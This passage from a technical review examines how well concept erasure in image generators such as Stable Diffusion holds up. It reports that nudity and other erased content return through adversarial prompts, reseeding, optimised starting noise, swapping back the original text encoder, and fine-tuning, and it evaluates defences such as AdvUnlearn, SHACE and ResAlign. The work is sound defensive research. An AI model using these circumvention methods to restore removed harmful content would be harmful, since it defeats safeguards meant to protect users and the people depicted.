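If the inference is right, the near-zero rates of OPSD-Erase (0%) and TRCE (0.7%) on UnlearnDiffAtk show that prompts designed for another model don't work on them, but not what a search against either method would find. EraseFlow failed on none of the Ring-A-Bell prompts but on 34% of those in the tests by Kusumba and colleagues, and MACE's failure rate rose from 9% to 73%. Robust erasure requires a low failure rate on fixed prompt lists, but that rate poorly predicts how well erasure holds when someone with the model's weights searches for a way around it.

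Models trained with the same unlearning method can also differ greatly in how well the erasure holds. DUO trains on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures, and one setting controls how close the model stays to the original. In Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, changing only that setting raised the share of Ring-A-Bell prompts that DUO blocked from 44% to 93%.

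The same paper has evidence that edited models keep some of the content they appear to have lost. Steering the weakest DUO model away from a list of words for nudity, a common safeguard during sampling, raised the share of blocked prompts only from 44% to between 48% and 57%, depending on the steering method. Shin and colleagues then recovered a vector that still represented nudity inside the edited model. Steering away from that vector instead raised the share to about 94%. The original model also produced a harmful picture from such a vector. DUO had apparently weakened the link between the usual words and nudity but left much of the concept in place, which would explain why unusual prompts can still produce it.

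### AdvUnlearn

AdvUnlearn (2024) includes searches for prompts that bring back erased content in its training. In each round, a search finds a prompt that still makes the current model generate nudity. The trainer then updates the text encoder so that this prompt stops working, and the next search runs against the new weights. Training on retention prompts limits the damage to other images.

AdvUnlearn trains against attacks, which made UnlearnDiffAtk much less effective. In tests by Kusumba and colleagues, the attack succeeded three times as often against RACE, another method that trains against attacks, as against AdvUnlearn. The comparison somewhat favours AdvUnlearn because it trained on the same attack, so an attack that searches differently might succeed more often. But AdvUnlearn's rates on the other prompt sets were also very low.

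Adversarial training is slow and makes pictures worse, and it also damages other concepts. When Pham and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to erase five objects, it removed them from every picture, but a classifier recognised other objects only 46% of the time. Using paired contexts raised this to 73% and still removed the five objects from 99% of pictures. The damage may therefore come partly from how AdvUnlearn chooses its targets, and adversarial training may not have to cause so much of it.

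The text encoder is a separate component, so users of an open model can replace an edited encoder with the original. Methods that edit the image network, such as EraseFlow, don't have this weakness.

### A common test bench

Eval-unlearn, a test bench by Mansi and colleagues, scores twelve methods on nine measures. Five fine-tune weights (including ESD, Concept Ablation and AdvUnlearn), two calculate new weights directly (UCE and MACE), and five act only during sampling. All start from Stable Diffusion 1.4 except Safe Latent Diffusion, which comes with its own variant of the model.

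Four of the nine measures are the unsafe rate on I2P and the success rates of the Ring-A-Bell, MMA and P4D attacks. The other five cover picture quality, how well the picture matches the prompt, and how well the model retains other concepts. The software records every setting alongside the scores and takes its defaults from the original papers or established practice. Recording the settings may matter as much as using the same prompts, given how much a single setting changed DUO's results. The results for nudity are on a public leaderboard that other researchers can add to.

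The benchmark doesn't yet resolve the disagreement over UnlearnDiffAtk because it doesn't include that attack. Its software can run the other searches and store the prompts they find, but Mansi and colleagues don't specify which model each search targets. If the software reuses stored prompts for every method, the test again uses fixed prompts. The first twelve methods don't include OPSD-Erase, TRCE or EraseFlow. None of the nine measures tracks how results vary with the starting noise.

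### The same prompt from different noise

Most tests generate one picture per prompt, using a fixed seed (a number that sets the starting noise). Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested other seeds in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*. For each of 200 prompts for nudity, they generated one picture with the fixed seed and 20 with different seeds, which gave 4,000 pictures from the different seeds. They scored the pictures with a detector called Open-NSFW2.

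The last column gives the share of pictures from other seeds in which nudity came back, counting only prompts that passed with the fixed seed.

| Method | Unsafe, fixed seed | Unsafe, 20 seeds | Nudity returns after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
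| RECELER | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues call this probabilistic forgetting and warn that nudity can return in up to 55% of pictures. The 55% is for Forget-Me-Not, which had hardly erased anything to begin with. With the stronger methods, nudity returns in 1% to 12% of pictures.

The overall unsafe rates barely change with more seeds, and for several methods they fall, so an average over many prompts is fairly reliable even with one picture per prompt. But one picture can't show that a particular prompt is safe, and a user needs no skill or adversarial prompt to try again. If every prompt that passed on ESD had the same 7% chance of producing nudity, a user who ran one of them 20 times would get nudity at least once about three times in four. The true figure must be lower because failures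 cluster on certain prompts. Judging by ESD's numbers, prompts that failed with the fixed seed failed again about half the time.

The proposed cause is that training with random starting noise wastes most of its updates on rollouts that no longer show the concept. The remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, spends the updates where the concept survives. At each step the model makes a picture from each of 20 starting noises, and a classifier gives picture $i$ a score $A_i$ between 0 and 1 for how clearly it shows the concept. The erasure loss for that noise then has the weight

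$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{\bar A+\gamma}$$

where $\bar A$ is the mean score and $\gamma$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With five noises scoring 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.2 and the weights are 4.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The trainer updates the model on only the four noises with the highest weights.

Over 20 seeds, this reduced the unsafe rate from 12.8% to 5.0% for ESD, from 12.3% to 1.5% for ACE, from 17.3% to 8.2% for RECELER and from 28.6% to 16.0% for EAP. NudeNet guided the training and a different detector, Open-NSFW2, did the scoring, so the reductions can't simply be the result of training against the detector used for the test. Human ratings of 2,000 pictures per method agreed closely. Ordinary pictures changed little, with FID slightly better for two methods and slightly worse for the other two. Scanning the noises lengthened ESD's training from about four and a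 half hours to seven and a half.

It also helped against adversarial prompts, although training used none. The success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk, which here had access to each edited model's weights, fell from 76% to 23% against ESD. Against ACE, it was only 2.8% even before the change, so some methods withstand this kind of attack without adversarial training.

The gains were smaller on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, adding the method to DUO reduced the unsafe rate over 20 seeds from 31% to 23%. On FLUX.1 dev, adding it to another eraser, EraseAnything, reduced the rate from 25% to 18%. The unedited FLUX.1 dev had a rate of only 39%.

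### Searching for the worst noise

A second study from largely the same group, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, goes further and optimises the starting noise. It uses the one-step models SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo. The approach is adversarial training again, as in AdvUnlearn, but with noise in place of prompts. Writing $G_S(x_1,c)$ for the picture that the student makes from starting noise $x_1$, each round first looks for

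$$x_1^\star\approx\arg\max_{x_1}\ R\big(G_S(x_1,c),c\big)+K(x_1)$$

where the reward $R$ is high for attractive pictures that match the erase prompt, and $K$ keeps the noise close to what a user might draw by chance. The trainer then applies the usual erasure loss to the picture from $x_1^\star$ and starts the next search against the updated model.

The table gives unsafe rates on SD-Turbo for the same 200 prompts, with 20 seeds each. The unedited model's rate was 51.3%. AGE is another fine-tuning method.

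| Method | Standard training | Adaptive Noise Sampling | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | 9.4% | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| EAP | 7.4% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 15.7% | 5.2% |
| RECELER | 16.9% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| ESD | 20.0% | 10.3% | 8.6% |

Optimised noise gave the lowest failure rate for all five methods, and people who rated 2,000 pictures per method also found fewer failures with it in every case. The reduction ranged from about a tenth for AGE, on the human ratings, to over nine tenths for RECELER.

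The group's earlier remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, did worse than standard training for AGE, EAP and ACE. For AGE and EAP, this may be because it ran for only a quarter as many updates, but ACE had the same number with both methods. It also searched only eight noises at a time, compared with 20 in the first study. Adaptive Noise Sampling therefore seems to depend on the model and settings more than the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 suggested.

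On this model, testing with a single seed would have led to the wrong conclusion about ESD. Failures fell only from 32 to 31 out of 200 with the fixed seed, but from 800 to 343 out of 4,000 with 20 seeds. For AGE and EAP, failures rose by two with the fixed seed but fell in the larger test.

Someone with the weights can also choose the starting noise, so Komaei Koma and colleagues ran the noise search against the finished models too. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector's average score for ESD rose from 0.09 with random noise to 0.61 with optimised noise. After training on optimised noise, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.26. RECELER's score rose from 0.12 to 0.51 with standard training and from 0.02 to 0.05 with training on optimised noise. Like model-specific prompts, noise optimised against a model can bring out harmful content that random tests mostly miss.

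Neither study covers OPSD-Erase, TRCE, EraseFlow or FlowErase. OPSD-Erase draws fresh random noise for every training rollout, as ESD does, so its training does not focus on the starting noises that still lead to nudity.

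## Whether fine-tuning brings the erased content back

Unlike rewording a prompt or changing the starting noise, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can undo an erasure for everyone who uses the model afterwards.

Fine-tuning can bring erased content back by accident or on purpose. In accidental recovery, the content returns after someone trains the model on unrelated pictures, such as photographs of a pet. In deliberate relearning, someone trains the model to produce the erased content again. A developer can reasonably hope to prevent accidental recovery, but preventing deliberate relearning is much harder.

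*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that many companies let customers fine-tune models without releasing the weights, and that harmless training data can accidentally weaken these models' safety too.

### The first evidence

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned the edited models, and measured how often the erased content appeared before and after fine-tuning. In one task they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. In another they erased cars, ships and birds and fine-tuned on subjects such as trout, bees and roses. The unsafe content in the table is hate, harassment, violence and self-harm. Scissorhands, like SalUn, retrains the weights that most affect the concept.

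| Method | Celebrities, before and after | Objects, before and after | Unsafe content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
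| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects. UCE's erasure hardly changed, even though Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned all of its weights and used only a LoRA for most other methods. They suggest that UCE's erasure lasts because it maps a name directly to something general, such as "a person", inside the cross-attention layers. UCE's stability on unsafe content is weak evidence that its erasure lasts, since it had removed so little of that content.

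The "unrelated" celebrity pictures are somewhat related to the erased faces. Training on ten famous faces may repair a damaged ability to draw famous faces in general, including the erased ones. With ESD, the erased content also came back more strongly as the number of erased concepts grew. The other six methods showed no such trend.

Fine-tuning occasionally brought erased content back under a prompt for something else. After fine-tuning on other objects, a MACE model that had unlearned cars, trucks, ships, cats and birds generated a car for the prompt "A photo of an airplane". Such cases made up about 0.4% of the MACE model's results on that task and at most 0.8% for any method, and three of the seven methods produced none.

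Suriyakumar and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that some recovery is inevitable. They study a linear model whose noise prediction is $Wx_t$, and they represent erasure by setting that prediction to zero in the directions that stand for the concept. The fine-tuning gradient in those directions is then at least

$$2\sigma_t\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how far the directions of the new training data overlap with the erased ones.

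It is doubtful, though, that the proof should represent erasure as predicting no noise in the concept's direction. With no noise predicted, everything in that direction counts as part of the picture. Suppose the mixing weights are 0.6 for the image and 0.8 for the noise, the picture has no trace of the concept (a value of 0), and the noise is 0.5. The state is then 0.4, and a noise prediction of zero gives an estimated picture of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Fine-tuning on such pictures teaches the model to predict the full 0.5, which lowers the estimate to zero. In this linear model, fine-tuning on pictures without the concept would therefore remove the concept rather than restore it. The experiments are much better evidence of recovery than the proof.

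### Four pictures of a dog

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures further from the erased content. They erased guns, nudity or Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught each edited model to draw one particular dog from four photographs. The table shows the results after 200 training steps with DreamBooth, a common way to teach a model a new subject from a few pictures. Co-Erasing trains on pictures of the concept as well as text. ResAlign and SHACE are designed to withstand fine-tuning.

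| Method | Gun, before and after | Nudity, before and after | Van Gogh, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 44% → 50% | 2% → 8% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 28% → 54% | 2% → 2% |
| SPM | 22% → 24% | 44% → 58% | 42% → 50% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 2% → 30% | 2% → 8% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 12% → 14% | 8% → 10% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 4% |

A dog has little to do with guns or nudity, so these results are stronger evidence of accidental recovery than the celebrity test. However, the recovery is smaller. ESD's rate for guns rose to 24%, compared with 95% for celebrities in the earlier study. The shorter training may explain some of the difference.

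UCE's nudity rate nearly doubled, so its stability in the earlier study doesn't hold for every concept. The cross-attention layers can redirect the few words in a celebrity's name, but many prompts lead to nudity without naming it.

With ordinary prompts, every rate for guns is a multiple of 2%, which fits a test of 50 pictures. If so, SHACE's 6% and ResAlign's 8% differ by one picture. Prompts optimised with UnlearnDiffAtk separate the two methods more clearly. After the dog training, these prompts brought guns back 56% of the time for ResAlign and 16% for SHACE. For nudity, SHACE's rate rose from 14% to 26% but remained below ResAlign's, which stayed at 38%.

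### SHACE and stable attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own part of the layer's weight matrices. SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure) starts by finding the heads that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes. To find them, Li and colleagues fine-tune the original model on a dog, a cat, a backpack, a toy car and a flower, using three customisation methods, and compare each head's output before and after training.

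One comparison concerns direction. Let the columns of $U_0$ span the eight main directions of a head's output before fine-tuning, and those of $U$ the main directions afterwards. The similarity is

$$\text{Sim}=\frac{\|U_0^\top U\|_F^2}{8}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they have nothing in common. With a single direction instead of eight, a rotation of 60 degrees would give 0.25. The other comparison measures the change in strength as $|\log(m/m_0)|$, where $m_0$ and $m$ are the average sizes of the output before and after. This treats doubling and halving alike. The final score increases with similarity, including similarity in the worst training run, and decreases with fluctuation and changes in strength.

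SHACE then erases the concept while keeping the 30 most stable cross-attention heads fixed. It uses ESD's target, computed with a frozen copy of the model, and trains on noised images of the concept that the original model generated beforehand.

Li and colleagues justify freezing the stable heads by arguing that these heads return to their original behaviour after fine-tuning and lose the edit. This may seem backwards, since an edit should last longest in the parts that later training changes least. As evidence, they report that in fine-tuned erased models, the outputs of stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads. But they took this measurement only after fine-tuning, so the erasure might have changed the stable heads less in the first place.

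The ablation raises a further doubt about the explanation. It uses the gun concept and the same dog training.

| Heads kept fixed during erasure | Plain prompts, before and after | Optimised prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 20 most stable | 4% → 4% | 14% → 18% |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
| 50 most stable | 6% → 6% | 20% → 22% |
| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
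| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

With no heads fixed, the rate for plain prompts rose from 0% to 34%, so keeping some heads fixed helps. The choice of heads hardly matters for plain prompts, since random heads and even the least stable ones did as well as the chosen ones. The stable heads do better against optimised prompts, but most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on dogs added 6 percentage points for SHACE, 8 for random heads and 10 for the least stable heads. Limiting where the edit can go therefore seems to make it last, but the stability scores don't explain why.

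Li and colleagues also included dogs among the subjects they used to choose the heads, which could favour SHACE in the main test, but other tests ease that concern. The plain rate was 4% after training on a person or a vase, and also 4% with two customisation methods not used to choose the heads. Training on the dog for three times as long raised it only to 8%. The erased model also learned the dog about as well as an unedited model did, so the erasure doesn't last merely because the model resists all new training.

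Developers can add the fixed heads to other methods. Adding them to ESD reduced the rate after fine-tuning from 24% to 10%, though optimised prompts still succeeded 45% of the time. The choice of heads is specific to each model, so developers have to repeat the search for each new model.

### Simulating later fine-tuning in ResAlign

In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that leading unlearning methods largely fail after fine-tuning, even when the new training data is harmless. In response, they developed ResAlign, which accounts for later fine-tuning during erasure and aims for weights $\theta$ that would remain safe after someone fine-tuned them.

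Running a full fine-tuning job for every update would take far too long. ResAlign approximates the result with a Moreau envelope, which looks for weights that suit the new pictures without moving far from the starting point. In outline,

$$\theta^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\phi}\Big[L_{\text{new}}(\phi)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\phi-\theta\|^2\Big]$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new pictures and a larger $\lambda$ allows more movement. The trainer then changes $\theta$ so that $\theta^*$ produces less harmful content. Implicit differentiation gives the effect of a change in $\theta$ without going back through every simulated training step:

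$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial\theta}=(I+\lambda H)^{-1}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_{\text{new}}$.

For example, suppose a model has one weight and draws nudes whenever it is above 0. Ordinary erasure stops at −1. The new pictures pull the weight towards 2, with $L_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12(\phi-2)^2$ and $\lambda=1$, so fine-tuning takes it to $(-1+2)/2=0.5$ and the model draws nudes again. ResAlign would account for this fine-tuning during erasure and move the weight further, say to −3. The same fine-tuning would then take it only to −0.5, and the model would still not draw nudes.

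A simulation covers only the kinds of training that the developer included. ResAlign varies the fine-tuning set-up during training to make the result more general, but in the SHACE paper, Li and colleagues expect it to be less reliable under unfamiliar methods. Their results partly support this, as ResAlign's rate for guns rose from 4% to 14% and 12% with two other customisation methods. However, the researchers who ran this comparison had developed a competing method.

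### Delaying relearning

Another approach is to make the erased content slow to relearn. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, train the edited model on the forgotten data again and add up how far its loss is from the best possible value at each step:

$$\text{Delay}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[L(\theta_k)-L^*\big]$$

A higher total is supposed to mean that the model has forgotten more thoroughly. The method increases the loss on the unwanted data and trains on the data to keep. It also repeatedly shrinks the weights and mixes in random noise, which moves the model part of the way back to an untrained state.

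Tran and Woo's method slowed relearning in image classifiers but not in Stable Diffusion. With ESD, the relearning delay was 538. Adding the noise lowered it to 524, and using the whole method lowered it to 517, so the models relearned slightly faster. With SalUn, the delay fell from 530 to 507. Tran and Woo acknowledge this in their results, although they claim in their abstract that the method also resists relearning in generative tasks. They attribute the result to the optimiser, because their theory assumes plain gradient descent and Stable Diffusion needs a more complex algorithm.

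The measure may be part of the problem because it adds up excess loss, so a model that starts out more damaged scores higher even if it relearns just as fast. If one model's excess loss goes 8, 4, 2, 1 and another's goes 4, 2, 1, 0.5, both halve at every step, but the totals are 15 and 7.5. Among the versions of each method in the Stable Diffusion results, a worse FID on ordinary pictures always goes with a longer delay. ESD's apparent resistance to relearning may therefore be mostly damage.

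Adding noise to ESD also cut its nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224 but made relearning slightly faster, so a lower unsafe rate at release does not guarantee that the content will stay erased after fine-tuning.

In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute the return of erased content to where the edited weights end up. Ordinary training brings the weights to a point where small changes no longer lower the loss. Erasure moves them away from that point, while the retention loss keeps them nearby. If the erasure loss never converges, the weights stop where small changes can still lower the original loss, and further training on unrelated images can move them back.

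Their remedy, DiMUM (Diffusion Model Unlearning by Memorization), pairs the erase prompt $c$ with pictures of something else and trains on them in the ordinary way:

$$L=\mathbb E\big\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_S(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is a noised replacement picture. The aim is to reach a new solution where ordinary training has nothing left to undo. In a test with Van Gogh's style, further training on other styles brought it back in all pictures for ESD and Concept Ablation, 78% for SalUn and 17% for DiMUM. Doubling the length of the erasure training reduced this to 39% for SalUn and 2% for DiMUM, but only to 98% for ESD.

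DiMUM's advantage is large, but the explanation fits ESD poorly. ESD's target comes from a frozen model, so its loss has a definite minimum at every state, yet the erased style still came back. Whether a style returns may depend more on how close the model stays to its original weights than on whether the loss settles. Calling the erasure "irreversible" also goes beyond the evidence, because the further training used no pictures of the erased style.

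### Deliberate relearning

Training on the erased content itself is a harder test than any of these. Li and colleagues state that erasing content by changing weights, as SHACE does, offers no general guarantee against such training. How much of the content returns depends on the pictures, the training method and the training time.

In *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Pan, Gao and colleagues present a defence that draws on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old abilities as it learns new ones. They warn that malicious fine-tuning can make a model harmful even if its developer cleaned the training data. A model that has never seen a kind of picture can still learn to make it, so erasure can at most make relearning as slow and expensive as learning for the first time.

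### Recovery in trajectory and teacher methods

None of these recovery experiments includes TRCE, ANT, EraseFlow, OPSD-Erase or FlowErase. The OPSD-Erase paper excludes later fine-tuning from its threat model. Its closest test is a sequence of ten erasures, in which the early ones survived the later rounds. But those rounds trained the model to erase more objects, whereas a user's fine-tuning would teach it new pictures.

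Results from the older methods suggest that training on-policy is not enough to make an edit last. ESD and SDD both train on rollouts of the edited model, yet both lost most of their erasure of celebrities. Concept Ablation, which uses the same target as OPSD-Erase, also failed completely in the Van Gogh test. UCE, which uses no sampling states, lasted best on names and objects.

In FlowErase-OPD's ablation, the retention teacher brought back much of the nudity until the developers shifted more effort to erasure. Fine-tuning on photographs of people would exert a similar pull with no erasure loss to oppose it, so it could bring the nudity back too.

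These results plausibly arise because the student starts as a copy of the original model and the loss depends only on its predictions. Training can reduce that loss by breaking the link between the erase prompt and the content while leaving the model able to draw it. The harmful vector that Shin and colleagues recovered from an edited model is consistent with this explanation.

A toy model with two weights shows why that would matter. Let $a$ be the ability to draw the content and $g$ the strength of its link to the prompt, so that the content appears with strength $ag$. An edited copy might have $a=1$ and $g=0$, while a model that never learned the content has $a=g=0.01$. Neither draws it. If we train both towards $ag=1$ by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1, the edited copy reaches 0.1 after one step and the other model reaches about 0.00012, because the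 edited copy's intact ability makes the missing link very quick to relearn.

LoRA probably makes the erased content easier to recover. A rank-8 edit to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix leaves its output unchanged for 992 of 1,000 independent input directions. A retention loss also discourages larger changes, which protects ordinary pictures but keeps the student close to the original model, which could draw the erased content. EraseFlow trains for only 20 iterations, so its weights may have moved especially little, but whether that makes recovery easier would have to be tested.

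### Starting from a fresh network

Research on language models supports this explanation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean and tried to make it forget Korean. For comparison, they trained an ideal model on the English text alone. They then trained two students, one starting as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to match the ideal model's outputs on both languages.

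Both students ended up with nearly the same outputs as the ideal model. When the researchers trained them on Korean again, the copy relearned it quickly, while the fresh student took about as long as the ideal model. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. The copy still contained knowledge that the ideal model had never learned, even though their outputs nearly matched.

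In practice no ideal model is available, so Lee and colleagues also used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. Again, students that started from random weights relearned much more slowly than their teachers. The benefit was smaller when the teacher was poor. In the arithmetic test, one unlearning method left a teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on the skills to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method. The student trained from that weaker teacher was less resistant to relearning.

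A cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+a\,b\,N$$

where $N$ is random noise. At $a=0$ the student is an ordinary copy, and at $a=b=1$ it is a fresh network. Training then repairs the damage by matching the unlearned model's outputs. More noise gives more resistance but needs a longer repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

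Training an early version of Stable Diffusion took roughly 150,000 GPU-hours. The same share of that, 60 to 80%, would be 90,000 to 120,000 GPU-hours, or 10 to 14 years on one GPU, whereas EraseFlow takes about three minutes. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from small language models. The resistance to relearning may not carry over to image generators either. Tran and Woo also mixed noise into the weights, and Stable Diffusion relearned the erased content no more slowly. However, they added the noise during erasure and did not follow it with a long distillation.

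The training procedure would have to change too. An untrained student's rollouts contain only noise, so on-policy training would help little at first. The student would need to train on noised pictures or the teacher's rollouts until it could generate pictures itself, and on-policy corrections could follow.

Distilling a slow image model into a few-step one can take as little as 32 GPU-hours, but the fast student usually starts from the slow model's weights, so it may inherit the erased ability. The extra compute would be smallest for a developer who already plans to train a new, smaller model from the outputs of a larger one, because the only added step would be erasing the content from the larger model first.
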